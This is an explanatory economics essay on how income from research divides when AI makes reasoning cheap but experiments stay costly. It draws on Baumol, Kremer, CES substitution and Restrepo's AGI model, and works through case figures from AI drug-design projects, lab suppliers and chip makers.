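# Who gains when AI makes cognition cheap but experiments stay costly

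## What happens to prices and incomes when one needed input becomes cheap

Research uses two broad kinds of input, cognition and experiment. Cognition is the reading, designing, predicting, coding and analysing that a person or a machine can do by reasoning alone. An experiment is any test that somebody has to run because nobody can reason out the result, such as a laboratory assay, a clinical trial or a trial training run of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. AI is lowering the cost of cognition much faster than the cost of experiments. This shifts income, and those who could gain are the owners of laboratories and data, the AI developers and owners of computing power, the people who work in research, and the public that uses the results. Economists have studied this kind of uneven progress for most of a century, and a few of their tools are enough to show what determines who gains.

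In a recent search for antibiotics, an AI system proposed far more molecules than researchers tested. Swanson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SyntheMol-RL*, built the system to design molecules against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium behind many drug-resistant infections. It searches a space of 46 billion compounds, whereas even large physical screens cover at most about a million, according to BioTechniques' *Generating novel antibiotic candidates with SyntheMol-RL*. Two versions of the system generated about 20,200 molecules. The team shortlisted 750 compounds from these, other computer methods and a random selection, then ordered 250 from two chemical suppliers and tested 196. Of the 79 tested compounds that came from SyntheMol-RL, 13 stopped the bacterium from growing at the team's low threshold dose. One of the 13 also halted the growth of a resistant strain in infected mice.

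All 79 molecules had already passed a cutoff for predicted activity, yet about five failed in the dish for each one that worked. The predictions also depended on experiments, since the team had first physically screened 10,716 compounds to get training data. Still, better cognition yielded more active molecules per test. The stronger version of the system produced 11 active molecules out of 38, the weaker version 2 out of 41, and the random selection none out of 44. At the weaker version's rate, finding 11 would have taken around 225 tests. The samples are small, but they show that better predictions greatly reduced the number of tests needed without making testing unnecessary.

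Other projects have an even tighter bottleneck. Krishnan and colleagues generated more than 36 million candidate molecules against gonorrhoea and tested 24 in the laboratory, of which seven were active, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Proteome-Wide Target Prioritization for Drug Discovery against Multidrug-Resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae*. A molecule that works in a dish still has to work in patients. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares the mid-stage clinical trial to a slow toll booth, where a Ferrari waits as long as an old Toyota.

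### Baumol's cost disease

A good or service can become more expensive even when nothing about it has changed. William Baumol explained how in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), and economists now call the effect Baumol's cost disease. He divided the economy into activities where output per hour of work grows steadily, such as manufacturing, and activities where it can hardly grow, such as a live performance by a horn quintet. A half-hour piece takes two and a half hours of labour, and neither critics nor the audience would welcome an attempt to use less.

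Suppose productivity and wages in the factories both rise by 2 percent a year. The cost of making a factory product stays the same, because output per hour rises as fast as the hourly wage. The musicians' productivity doesn't change, but their pay has to keep up or they will eventually leave for other work. So the cost of a performance rises by 2 percent a year and doubles in 35 years. In Baumol's two-sector model, one sector's productivity grows and the other's stays constant. The cost of the constant sector's product relative to the growing sector's rises in proportion to e^(rt), where r is the growing sector's yearly productivity growth and t is time in years. This holds whatever happens to the general level of wages.

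How much people then spend on each product depends on demand. If buyers keep splitting their spending in the same proportions, the quintet's share stays constant and the number of performances falls towards zero relative to factory goods. Baumol thought this had more or less happened to large stately houses. If buyers instead insist on a fixed ratio of performances to factory goods, more and more of the labour force must move into the activity that does not improve, and the growth of the whole economy slows towards zero. He put education nearer to this second case. Drug research looks closer to it too, since a drug candidate needs a trial however little its design cost.

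In Baumol's model, nobody earns extra from being in the sector where productivity grows slowly. Musicians earn what everyone else earns, because workers can move between sectors. Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe's problems?* makes the same point with hairdressers, who earn far more than in 1950 because pay rose elsewhere. Spending on experiments could grow in the same way, because technicians, nurses and animal keepers cost more, without making the laboratory's owner any better off.

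### Kremer's O-ring model

Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, started from a different problem: in many kinds of production, one bad step ruins all the others. He took the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the cold made one of them, the rubber O-rings, malfunction. In his model a product needs n tasks. The quality q of each task is the fraction of the product's full value that survives it, so a q of 0.95 might mean a 95 percent chance of doing the job perfectly and a 5 percent chance of making the product worthless. Leaving capital and scale aside, expected output is proportional to the product of the qualities:

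q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Quantity cannot make up for quality here. Two mediocre chefs do not add up to one good one.

Suppose a drug project has three tasks, which are choosing a biological target, designing a molecule and running a trial, and its output is the product of their qualities. If each has a quality of 0.5, output is 0.125. If AI makes the design step perfect, output rises to 0.25. Design can't raise it any further, but any improvement in the trial is now worth twice as much as before. Kremer's own example runs in the opposite direction. Halving the quality of two tasks cuts output by 75 percent, and cuts the gain from improving any other task by the same percentage.

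He also concluded that firms with excellent people in every other task gain the most from an excellent person in the last one, so they bid the most for that person. In research, this suggests that whoever holds the best designs will pay the most for the most reliable laboratories. Economists have since applied the same multiplication to jobs that AI only partly automates.

Baumol's and Kremer's models address different problems, though people often cite them together because both describe an output limited by its least improved part. Baumol's model is about how relative costs change over time, and it assumes that every performance succeeds. Kremer's is about quality and failure, and it applies even when costs aren't changing. Clinical trials, for example, can become more expensive every year even if all of them are run properly, while a cheap assay that gives false readings can ruin a project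 even if its price never changes. The distinction matters for income because a funder pays more for the same test in the first case and pays extra for a better test in the second.

Neither model has a dial for the thing that the antibiotic example raised, which is how far good predictions can stand in for tests.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. John Hicks introduced it in 1932, and Joan Robinson did so separately in 1933. HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* defines it as the percentage change in the proportions of two inputs for a given percentage change in the rate at which one can stand in for the other. When buyers choose the cheapest mix, that rate equals the ratio of the two prices. So if cognition becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to experiments and the elasticity is 0.5, researchers will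 use about 0.5 percent more cognition per experiment. Because the relative price falls by more than use rises, spending on cognition shrinks relative to spending on experiments. If the elasticity is 2, they will use about 2 percent more cognition per experiment, and spending on cognition will grow relative to spending on experiments.

An input's income share is the part of total income or spending that goes to it. When one input grows faster than another, its share rises if the elasticity of substitution between them is above one and falls if it is below one. *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth* (de La Grandville and Solow, 2016) traces this standard proposition back to Hicks. Economists call inputs complements when more of one raises the value of the other. An elasticity below one means the inputs are hard enough to substitute for each other that the scarcer one becomes a bottleneck.

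A formula makes this exact. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, traces it to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow; the letters stand for "constant elasticity of substitution". For research output Y, made from cognition C and experiments E with equal weights, it reads:

Y = (½ C^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula reduces to Y = 2/(1/C + 1/E). When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(CE). When σ is 2, ρ is ½. The example starts with one unit of each input, which gives an output of 1 and an income share of 50 percent for each. Cognition then rises to 100 while experiments stay at 1. The payments in the last two columns are in units of research output, and each input earns what its last unit adds to output.

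| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Share going to experiments | Paid to experiments | Paid to cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 99% | 1.96 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 30.25 | 9% | 2.75 | 27.5 |

If the elasticity of substitution between cognition and experiments is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in cognition slightly less than doubles output, and almost all the income goes to the suppliers of experiments. The price of cognition relative to that of experiments has to fall 10,000-fold before researchers will use that much cognition. If the elasticity is 2, the relative price only has to fall tenfold, output rises thirtyfold, and the suppliers of cognition receive most of the income.

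The suppliers of experiments receive more research output when the elasticity is 2 (2.75 units) than when it is 0.5 (1.96 units), because 9 percent of the larger total exceeds 99 percent of the smaller one. They receive the most in the middle row. Laboratory owners therefore have no simple reason to hope that experiments prove irreplaceable, unless total research spending is roughly fixed, in which case only their share matters.

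Output also has a ceiling when the elasticity is below one. At 0.5, with equal weights, output can never exceed 2 while E stays at 1, however much cognition is added. Conversable Economist reports a historical comparison from Stanford economist Charles Jones. A desk today holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person sitting at it is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. In the formula, increasing cognition from 100 units to 100 million would raise output from 1.98 to 2.00.

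The ceiling on output depends on the initial shares of spending on cognition and experiments, and an even split is only a convenient assumption. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the ceiling is initial output divided by the initial share spent on experiments. At that elasticity, AI could raise output at most tenfold in a field that spends 10 percent of its money on experiments, but only by about 11 percent in a field that spends 90 percent on them.

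*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, used this formula to connect Baumol's argument to AI. It modelled the whole economy as a combination of tasks with an elasticity below one, which it called a "weak link" production function. Two forces affect the share of income that goes to automated tasks. As machines get cheaper and more plentiful, the price of what they make falls, and so does their share. As machines take over more tasks, their share rises. In one of the paper's examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, and the two forces balance with about a third of income going to capital and two thirds to labour, even though people do a shrinking share of the tasks. Benjamin Jones has since written a similar model of research itself. The table above includes only the first force, because it treats the border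 between cognition and experiments as fixed. If robots or simulations start to do what now counts as an experiment, the border moves and some of the income moves with it.

### Why a high share need not mean a high profit

So far we have held the quantity of experiments fixed at 1. In practice, a higher price tends to increase the supply of experiments, which changes who gains.

The elasticity is still 0.5. Research funders have a combined budget of 2, and at the start a unit of cognition and a unit of experiments each cost 1. The funders buy one of each and get an output of 1. If cognition then becomes free, it no longer limits output, so output is twice the number of experiments, and the funders can spend their whole budget on experiments.

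In the first case, laboratories cannot run more experiments than before. Funders use the money they saved on cognition to bid the price of an experiment up to 2. Output doubles because cognition is free. If the old price of 1 was just enough to keep the laboratories running, the other half of the budget is rent, meaning payment to the owner of an input above what is needed to keep that input supplied.

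If instead anyone can set up more laboratories at the old cost, the price stays at 1, the funders buy two units, output quadruples, and there is no rent. Experiments take the entire budget in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from the income share alone. Laboratory owners double their income for the same work in the first case, but in the second the money pays for twice the work, and the gain goes to the funders and whoever benefits from the research.

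Real cases fall in between, depending on the supply elasticity, which measures how much the quantity of an input grows when its price rises. At an elasticity of one, a 10 percent higher price leads to about 10 percent more experiments. In this example, the price would then settle at 1.41 and output at 2.83, and a quarter of the budget would go to new rent. More generally, new rent takes a fraction 1/(2(1 + η)) of the budget, where η is the supply elasticity, so it falls to an eighth at an elasticity of three.

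The idea predates the formula for substitution. In *Economic Essays in Honor of John Bates Clark* (1927), Paul Douglas used numerical cases to work out how two inputs would divide the gains from a general improvement in efficiency. An input gained the most when its supply was completely fixed, and less when its supply could respond. Douglas concluded that the larger share of the benefit goes to the input whose supply increases least.

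The fixed budget is also an assumption, and Baumol's point about demand applies here. If funders wanted only as much research as before, free cognition would let them get it with half the experiments, and laboratories would lose business. Cheaper cognition raises the demand for experiments only if the demand for research grows enough as its price falls. Specifically, the price elasticity of that demand must exceed the elasticity of substitution between cognition and experiments. With a fixed budget, the price elasticity is one, which is enough when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 but not when it is 2, in which case free cognition would draw the whole budget away from experiments.

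An experiment also combines several inputs, including chemists' labor, lab benches, chemical building blocks and tested reactions. In the SyntheMol-RL project, Enamine could offer only 66 percent of the compounds that Swanson and colleagues requested, and it made 79 percent of those they ordered. For WuXi, the figures were 56 and 71 percent. If such companies can hire more chemists at the going wage and build more benches, higher demand will mostly lead to more compounds. If trained chemists are scarce, they can hold out for better pay. If only a couple of firms hold the stocks of building blocks and the tested reactions, the rent will go to their shareholders. The division of income therefore depends on how far better reasoning can replace tests, how fast the supply of tests grows when their price rises, and who owns the inputs that stay scarce.

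## The case that owners of laboratories and data gain most

The simplest answer is that whoever owns what stays scarce gains most. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) make this argument for business readers in *AI doesn’t end scarcity. It relocates it*: "The value migrates to the bottleneck and settles with whoever holds it." If AI makes molecular designs nearly free and tests stay expensive, the firms that run the tests and the firms that keep the results hold the bottleneck. Two economic arguments support this view, one about inventions that rivals can easily copy and the other about an economy in which machines make almost everything else abundant.

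### Complementary assets

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why firms that invent something often earn less from it than firms that arrive later. He used the example of EMI, a British music and electronics company that brought the CT scanner to the American market in 1973. Hospitals that bought a scanner also needed training and servicing, which EMI had little experience of providing and General Electric had plenty. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight.

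In Teece's explanation, an invention earns money only in combination with what he called complementary assets, such as a factory, a repair service or a sales force. If patents or secrecy keep imitators away, the inventor has time to build or hire these assets. But if imitators can copy the idea, competition drives down its price, and the profit goes to whoever holds the complementary assets.

Those assets also have to be hard to obtain. Many factories can make running shoes, so a shoe designer can hire one at the going rate. But Mazda's rotary engine and the specialised repair shops that serviced it depended on each other. Teece expected owners of specialised assets to gain much more from someone else's invention than owners of general-purpose assets.

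A recent test in protein design shows how this might apply to AI. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target protein, and many drugs work by binding to a target. In August the AI developer Anthropic published *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), which describes a test of its Claude models' ability to design binders from scratch. This work has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Anthropic reports that the models succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Between 22 and 35 percent of the designs bound, depending on the setup, compared with 10 to 15 percent in a typical campaign. Adaptyv Bio, which makes and tests proteins for customers, measured 1,320 of the designs and found that 354 bound their target.

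That is an average of about 25 binders for each target where Claude succeeded. Drugs are an awkward case for Teece's argument because patents protect new molecules better than they protect most inventions, so a rival can't simply copy a patented binder. But a rival with a similar model may not need to, since it can design one of the many other binders for the same target. If the same becomes true of molecules that work in patients, a design alone will sell for little. Buyers will pay for evidence that a particular molecule is safe and effective, and producing that evidence takes laboratories and trials. Similarly, a model can propose a new battery material, but a carmaker needs one that somebody has made, charged and discharged a thousand times, and learned to produce by the tonne.

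The binder project also shows a weakness in the argument. Twist Bioscience, a Californian company that makes synthetic DNA, did the same kind of work for Anthropic as Adaptyv did. Twist's marketing flyer, *Anthropic designed. Twist delivered*, reports that the company handled 1,260 designs and provided data in under 21 days. A customer who can send the same sequence files to either laboratory is in much the same position as the shoe designer.

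Other tests are harder to buy. Huxiu's *AI制药狂奔之后，突然踩下刹车* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in the drug industry, contrasts the drug company Recursion's automated system, which runs about 2.2 million cell experiments a week, with some functional screens, which check whether a molecule has the desired biological effect. In those screens, a technician gets through only three or four plates a day, or a little over 300 samples. By Teece's argument, the owners of these slower screens gain much more than the owners of automated systems like Recursion's.

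### A model with a third, scarce input

Teece explained how one firm loses its profit to another. Benzell, Brynjolfsson and Saint-Jacques (2021), in *Digital Abundance Meets Bottlenecks*, asked what happens to a whole economy when digital technology makes both labour and capital abundant. They wanted to explain why ordinary workers' share of American income and the return on ordinary capital had both fallen since the 1980s. This should not happen in a competitive economy with only those two inputs, because better technology raises total income, and if workers get a smaller share of it, the owners of capital must get more. They concluded that the difference was going to a third input, which they called B, for bottleneck.

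In their model, ordinary labour and capital combine into a bundle T, and T combines with B to make output Y. The formula is the one used earlier for cognition and experiments, with T in the place of cognition, B in the place of experiments, and the weights β₁^(1/σ) and β₂^(1/σ) instead of the two halves. The elasticity σ is now the one between T and B. The model assumes perfect competition, supplies of labour and B that do not respond to price at all, and households that save a constant fraction of their income. B's share of income is then:

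β₂^(1/σ) × (Y/B)^(1/σ − 1)

The authors set σ at 0.33 to fit American data, which makes the last exponent about 2. If B doesn't grow, its share therefore rises roughly with the square of output, so a 40 percent increase in output roughly doubles it.

When σ is below one, better technology reduces the ordinary inputs' share of income, as it did for cognition, though wages may still rise. Wages and interest rates fall only if B is even harder to replace. In the main example, where labour and capital split the bundle's income in fixed proportions, they fall immediately if σ is smaller than B's share of income. If B receives half of all income, for instance, σ must be below 0.5. Further saving then adds to the capital stock and pushes interest rates down more.

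Benzell and colleagues estimated that B's share of the value added by American non-financial corporations rose from 6.7 percent in 1984 to a peak of 31.4 percent in 2006. That is just under 33 percent, so even then better technology would not have cut wages immediately. But in the model, a 1 percent increase in the ordinary bundle at that peak would have raised wages by only about 0.05 percent.

These estimates measure B indirectly, as the pay of the top 3 percent of earners plus whatever corporate income was left after ordinary wages, the normal return on capital and taxes. The authors acknowledge that payments to an unmeasured input look exactly like the markup a firm with little competition would charge. The housing boom also inflated the 2006 figure. So the data support the claim that ordinary workers and ordinary capital received less, but they are weaker evidence that a scarce productive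 input received the rest.

B mainly stands for exceptionally talented people, not laboratories. An earlier version of the paper, *Digital Abundance and Scarce Genius* (Benzell and Brynjolfsson, 2019), called the input "genius". The paper also considers assets that firms own, such as patents, business processes and dominant online platforms. The mathematics would work equally well for clinical trial networks or animal facilities, provided that nobody can easily build more of them. The result depends mostly on that condition, because if B grew as fast as output, the formula above would give it a constant share.

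The model also implies that, among owners, the gain goes to those who held B before the market noticed the bottleneck. If people can buy and sell B, its price equals the present value of its future earnings, so later buyers pay for those earnings in advance and get only a normal return. Twist's shares traded between $26 and $220 in the year to mid-November 2026 and then stood at about $112, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Twist Bioscience (TWST) Stock Price, News & Analysis*. At that price, early shareholders had done very well, but those who bought near the top had lost about half their money.

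### What suppliers of experiments earn so far

Twist is a useful test because it reports its AI-related income separately. Its revenue from AI drug discovery rose 175 percent to roughly $59.1 million in the financial year that ended in September 2026, out of total sales of $459.4 million, according to company results reported in *Twist CEO sees potential for triple-digit AI order growth* (Buntz, 2026). Total sales the year before were $376.6 million (Associated Press, *Twist Bioscience*, 2025). AI drug discovery therefore accounted for about 13 percent of revenue but 45 percent of its growth. Without it, sales would have grown by about 13 percent instead of 22 percent. Twist expects about $100 million from this work in the 2027 financial year.

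Emily Leproust, chief executive of Twist Bioscience, told investors on a call in August that only a handful of organisations had been using AI for their first antibody screen a year earlier. She said the customers now included large drug companies, biotechnology firms without their own laboratories and major technology companies. Twist's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) describes some of them as returning repeatedly because they use the test results from each batch to design the next.

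GenScript, a contract supplier of genes and proteins, seems to be growing in the same way. Its AI drug discovery business doubled in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to *复刻“半导体时刻”？*, 鲍's summary of an October essay by Freda Duan, a partner at the investment firm Altimeter Capital. Duan compares suppliers like Twist and GenScript to the makers of memory chips and power equipment, whose sales rose sharply after AI companies bought up the available processors. On this account, investors in the drug boom of 2020 and 2021 expected AI to reduce the number of physical tests, but investors now expect it to produce so many plausible candidates that the number of tests rises.

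The binder results are compatible with both expectations. Claude's higher success rate means that a customer needs fewer tests to get ten binders for one target, but one who can now afford to pursue 15 targets at once will order more tests. Twist's orders suggest that the second effect has been stronger so far, at least among its own customers.

### Whether the orders bring rent

Rising orders show higher demand, but not that laboratory owners are earning economic rent. Prices, waiting times and profit margins are better evidence. If laboratories are scarce, the price of an identical test should rise, or waiting times should lengthen where suppliers are reluctant to charge regular customers more. Owners' profits should also stay high after they pay for equipment, research and sales, even though other firms want a share of the business.

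Twist's prices seem to be falling. The company shipped 56 percent more genes in the June 2026 quarter than a year earlier, according to Pulse 2.0's *Twist Bioscience*, while revenue in the division that sells them rose by 39 percent. The division's revenue per gene therefore fell by about 11 percent. This is only a rough guide to price, because the division also sells proteins and antibody data, and customers may have moved to cheaper products.

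Waiting times have fallen much further. Twist Bioscience told investors that over three years it had cut its turnaround time by roughly 73 percent and its manufacturing costs by 60 percent. It also quadrupled its capacity to make oligonucleotides, the short strands of DNA from which it assembles genes, over that period, and it plans about $75 million of capital spending in the 2027 financial year. This resembles the earlier example in which anyone can add laboratories at the old cost, except that here the cost is falling.

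The margins are harder to interpret. Twist's gross margin, the part of revenue left after production costs, was 52.8 percent in the June quarter, up 1.2 percentage points from the quarter before. But gross margin leaves out research, sales and administration. After all costs, Twist lost about 28 cents for every dollar of revenue in the 2026 financial year, by 24/7 Wall St.'s figures, compared with about 21 cents the year before. In the final quarter it made a profit of $2.2 million on a measure called adjusted EBITDA, which excludes interest, taxes and the wear on equipment, among other things.

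A supplier can earn rent while its prices fall if its costs fall faster than its rivals'. This is the best argument that Twist's owners will gain. The company makes DNA on a patented silicon chip, and it kept about 70 percent of its additional revenue in the June quarter after production costs. If it can keep that up as sales grow, and competitors can't match its costs, it could become very profitable. But its rent would come from a better production method, not from a general shortage of laboratories. That advantage may not last. Twist's president, Patrick Finn, told investors that venture capital firms have invested heavily in other ways of making DNA.

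GenScript's capacity also appears to be keeping up with demand. The company advertises that it can test more than 4,000 designs a day. 鲍 reports that Duan, after enquiries in the industry, put the real figure at about 8,000, with 16,000 possible by the end of 2026. If a supplier can double its capacity about as fast as its orders double, customers have little reason to bid up the price.

Real shortages are more likely further along, at the contract research firms that test drug candidates in animals and run trials for drug companies. 鲍 reports that the price of research primates is close to its previous peak and that capacity at these firms remains tight. A high price for an identical animal would indicate rent, since breeders can't produce adult monkeys at short notice. But the rent may go to the breeders, while the contract research firms just pay more for their animals. To show that the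 firms gain, one would need evidence that their margins are rising on comparable studies while their customers wait longer. Duan's account of tight capacity, written from an investor's point of view, is a reason to look for that evidence but doesn't establish that the firms gain.

For now, the suppliers with the clearest growth in AI orders show few signs of earning scarcity rent. Owners of slow, specialised tests are stronger candidates, but there is little evidence on their profits.

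### Why failed experiments are worth keeping

An experiment produces a physical result, such as a protein that binds, and a record of what happened, which a developer can use to train the next model. Both can be owned. A laboratory can sell an hour of its machines only once, but the owner of a data set can use or license it any number of times. In principle, this makes the data more valuable.

Training AI models also makes failed tests valuable. Of the 1,320 candidate binders that Adaptyv Bio tested, 966 did not bind. A drug company looking for a product would once have had little use for these failures, but a model trained only on successes cannot learn what separates the two. A protein may fail because cells do not produce it, because it does not attach to the target or because it attaches too weakly, and each kind of failure calls for a different correction.

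Information theory gives a rough estimate of how much information the failures add. It measures how surprising a result is, in units called bits. If a model gives every design the same chance of binding, about 27 percent, each success provides 1.9 bits and each failure 0.45. Over the whole project, the failures provide about 435 bits and the successes about 672, so nearly two fifths of the information comes from failures. The calculation ignores what the model could learn from the details of each design, but it shows why a developer would want the complete record.

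Failed experiments are also hard to find elsewhere, because scientists tend to publish what worked. Huxiu reports that their absence can distort what a model learns. Published results for the same molecule may also disagree, because laboratories use different methods and conditions. Companies that once hoped to train on public data have concluded that they need to run their own standardised experiments. One person in the industry told Huxiu that public data doesn't protect a company from competitors, because anyone can download it.

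The laboratory that runs a test often does not own the data it produces. In the binder project, Twist Bioscience made the proteins, measured them and returned a data set ready for training. In its flyer, Twist writes that Anthropic "designs and retrains" and Twist does everything in between. The customer pays the laboratory for the tests and gets the lasting benefit of the results. This helps explain why some AI developers have begun to build their own laboratories, and why large drug companies with decades of records may be better placed than the firms that run tests for them.

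### Why data rents are less secure

Competitors may be able to copy data, whereas they would have to build a laboratory. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, point out that this also makes data difficult to sell, because buyers can't judge a data set's quality without examining it, and once they have examined it they may have copied it. Free public collections, such as the Protein Data Bank of protein structures, also limit what private owners can charge.

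Owners can also lose control of their data through theft. In June 2026 a hacker group broke into the drug company Novo Nordisk and demanded about $25 million. According to Huxiu, the group said it had taken more than a terabyte of files, of which only about 407 megabytes were proprietary biological and chemical training data. Huxiu takes the small size as a sign that such data are scarce, although the hackers may not have found everything. The small size also makes the data easy to steal, since 407 megabytes would fit on an ordinary memory stick.

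Competitors can also produce similar data themselves. At GenScript's advertised rate of 4,000 designs a day, a project the size of Adaptyv's would use about a third of one day's capacity, with results in four to seven days. Apart from a premium for saving time, nobody will pay much more for an old data set than it costs to run the tests again, so existing results lose value as testing gets cheaper. Data from quick binding tests should therefore lose value fast. Records of how thousands of patients responded to a drug over several years should hold their value much better, because a competitor would need just as long to replace them.

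The third threat is pooling, and the clearest example is TuneLab, which the drug company Eli Lilly launched in September 2025. Lilly lets smaller biotechnology companies use models trained on decades of its own research data. In return, the companies contribute what they learn from their own experiments through federated learning, in which each company trains the model on its own computers and shares the resulting changes to the model without sharing the data. More than 125 companies now take part, according to Huxiu.

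Federated learning avoids the problem of inspection, since participants can benefit from Lilly's data without seeing them. But it makes owning such data less of an advantage. A small company that can get good predictions from TuneLab has less reason to pay a third party for a similar data set. Lilly gives up some exclusivity, though it keeps its original records and gets a model that improves with every participant's experiments. Owners of medium-sized collections are more likely to lose, because they now compete with a pool and have too little data to run their own.

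Lilly still has to buy new tests, even though it has decades of records and more than a hundred partners adding to them. In September 2026 it brought three laboratory suppliers into TuneLab. Twist supplies antibody measurements for one of the models, Ginkgo Bioworks tests how the body absorbs and breaks down small molecules, and GenScript makes and analyses proteins.

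## The case that AI developers and owners of computing power gain most

Cheap cognition still runs on chips, which are scarce in late 2026. If laboratories can expand faster than the supply of computing power, the profits from that scarcity may go to chip designers, chip makers and data centre operators. AI developers could also gain if their models are hard to replace or if they own the laboratories their models depend on.

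### Rents on computing power

Owners of computing power can get richer even as cognition gets cheaper. Suppose an hour on a chip produces one unit of cognition, which sells for $2, and better models then let the same hour produce ten units. If the price per unit falls to 50 cents, the chip's owner earns $5 an hour and both owner and user gain, but if it falls to 10 cents, the owner earns only $1. Whether the owner gains depends on how much more cognition people want as it gets cheaper.

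If chips were used only for research, the price could easily fall that far, because a shortage of experiments limits how much extra cognition researchers can use. But the same chips can design molecules or write software, so research groups have to pay what other users would pay, just as an orchestra has to match factory wages to keep its musicians. Chip owners can therefore do well even if research alone would not have made them rich.

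Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI runs on, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. Both keep most of their revenue as operating profit, which is profit before interest and taxes. The table compares them with the two largest independent AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia published its figures in November, and TSMC's come from 박's *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (2026). Anthropic's come from the filing for its stock market listing, which Rijo (2026) summarises in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. OpenAI's come from 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

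| Company | Latest quarter ends | Revenue | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 67% |
| TSMC | 30 September 2026 | $46.7 billion | 59% |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −3% |
| OpenAI | 30 September 2026 | $10.0 billion | −109% |

Differences in accounting explain a little of the gap. Anthropic's loss includes $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. Without those charges and stock compensation, its margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent the quarter before, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock compensation, and including it would lower the margin to about −135 percent. Still, Nvidia's operating profit of $77.5 billion in one quarter was almost three times the two developers' combined revenue.

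A high margin does not prove that Nvidia earns rent, since it also has to recover years of development spending. But computing power, unlike Twist Bioscience's products, also shows the other signs of scarcity. Prices are rising, and customers can't get as much as they want. In their May 2026 essay *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that rental prices were rising even for Hopper chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines were becoming the main limit on supply. AI chips took 9 percent of those lines' output in 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 60 percent for 2026 and 90 percent for 2027.

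The shortage of computing power has raised Anthropic's costs. Its accounts show that in the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, nearly 30 percent of its operating expenses. The company told investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo conclude that the rents are going to TSMC, Nvidia and the three large memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They also ask why Nvidia and TSMC ration their products instead of raising prices until demand matches supply. Their explanation is that both companies want the market to grow so that they can sell more later. But if contract prices are below what buyers would pay, the buyers who hold those contracts keep some of the rent. A cloud company or AI developer that signed early pays less for the same chip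 than one that rents by the month, and a data-centre owner with spare capacity can charge that higher monthly price.

Chip companies' margins may have peaked. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a decline in TSMC's gross margin to larger shipments from its new 2-nanometre process. Both declines are small, and from very high levels. How long the rents last will depend mainly on how fast the supply of chips grows.

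### Restrepo's model of growth after AGI

Today's chip rents exist because computing power, or compute, is scarce. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that compute becomes abundant, but reaches a similar conclusion about who receives the income. He also assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in his model means that compute can do every kind of economically valuable work.

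Output in the model depends on the quantities of many kinds of work, and doubling all of them doubles output. People and compute can each do any kind of work. Restrepo writes the total amount of one kind as:

X = L + Q/α

Here L is the amount of a given kind of work that people do, Q is the compute assigned to that work, and α is the compute needed to do one unit of it. The value of α is low for work that is easy for machines and high for work that is very hard for them, but it is always finite.

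Restrepo then divides work into bottlenecks and the rest, which is supplementary. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Fortune (2026) quotes one of his examples, reducing existential risks. Performing a horn quintet is probably supplementary, because an economy can keep growing with a fixed number of concerts.

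As compute grows, bottleneck work that only people do becomes more and more valuable, because the number of people is limited. Automating this work has a finite cost, so automation eventually becomes worthwhile, however high α is. Once compute does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, adding compute is enough to keep the economy growing. People may still do some supplementary work, if only because automating it isn't worth the compute.

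Pay then has a ceiling. If an analyst's hour of work takes three units of compute to reproduce, no employer will pay the analyst more than three units of compute cost. That cost is whatever the three units would have earned in their best other use. In the long run, output takes a simple form:

Y = A(Q + N)

In this version, Q is all the compute in the economy, N is the compute it would take to reproduce all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Total wages are AN, so workers' share of income is N/(Q + N). If N and Q are both 100, workers get half of income. If Q rises to 9,900, output is 50 times larger but total wages are the same, so workers get 1 percent of income and the owners of compute get the rest.

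In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains. One way to see why is that people could always ignore the machines and keep producing with one another as they did before. Individual workers can still lose if their skill becomes cheap to reproduce, and everyone who owns no compute falls far behind those who do.

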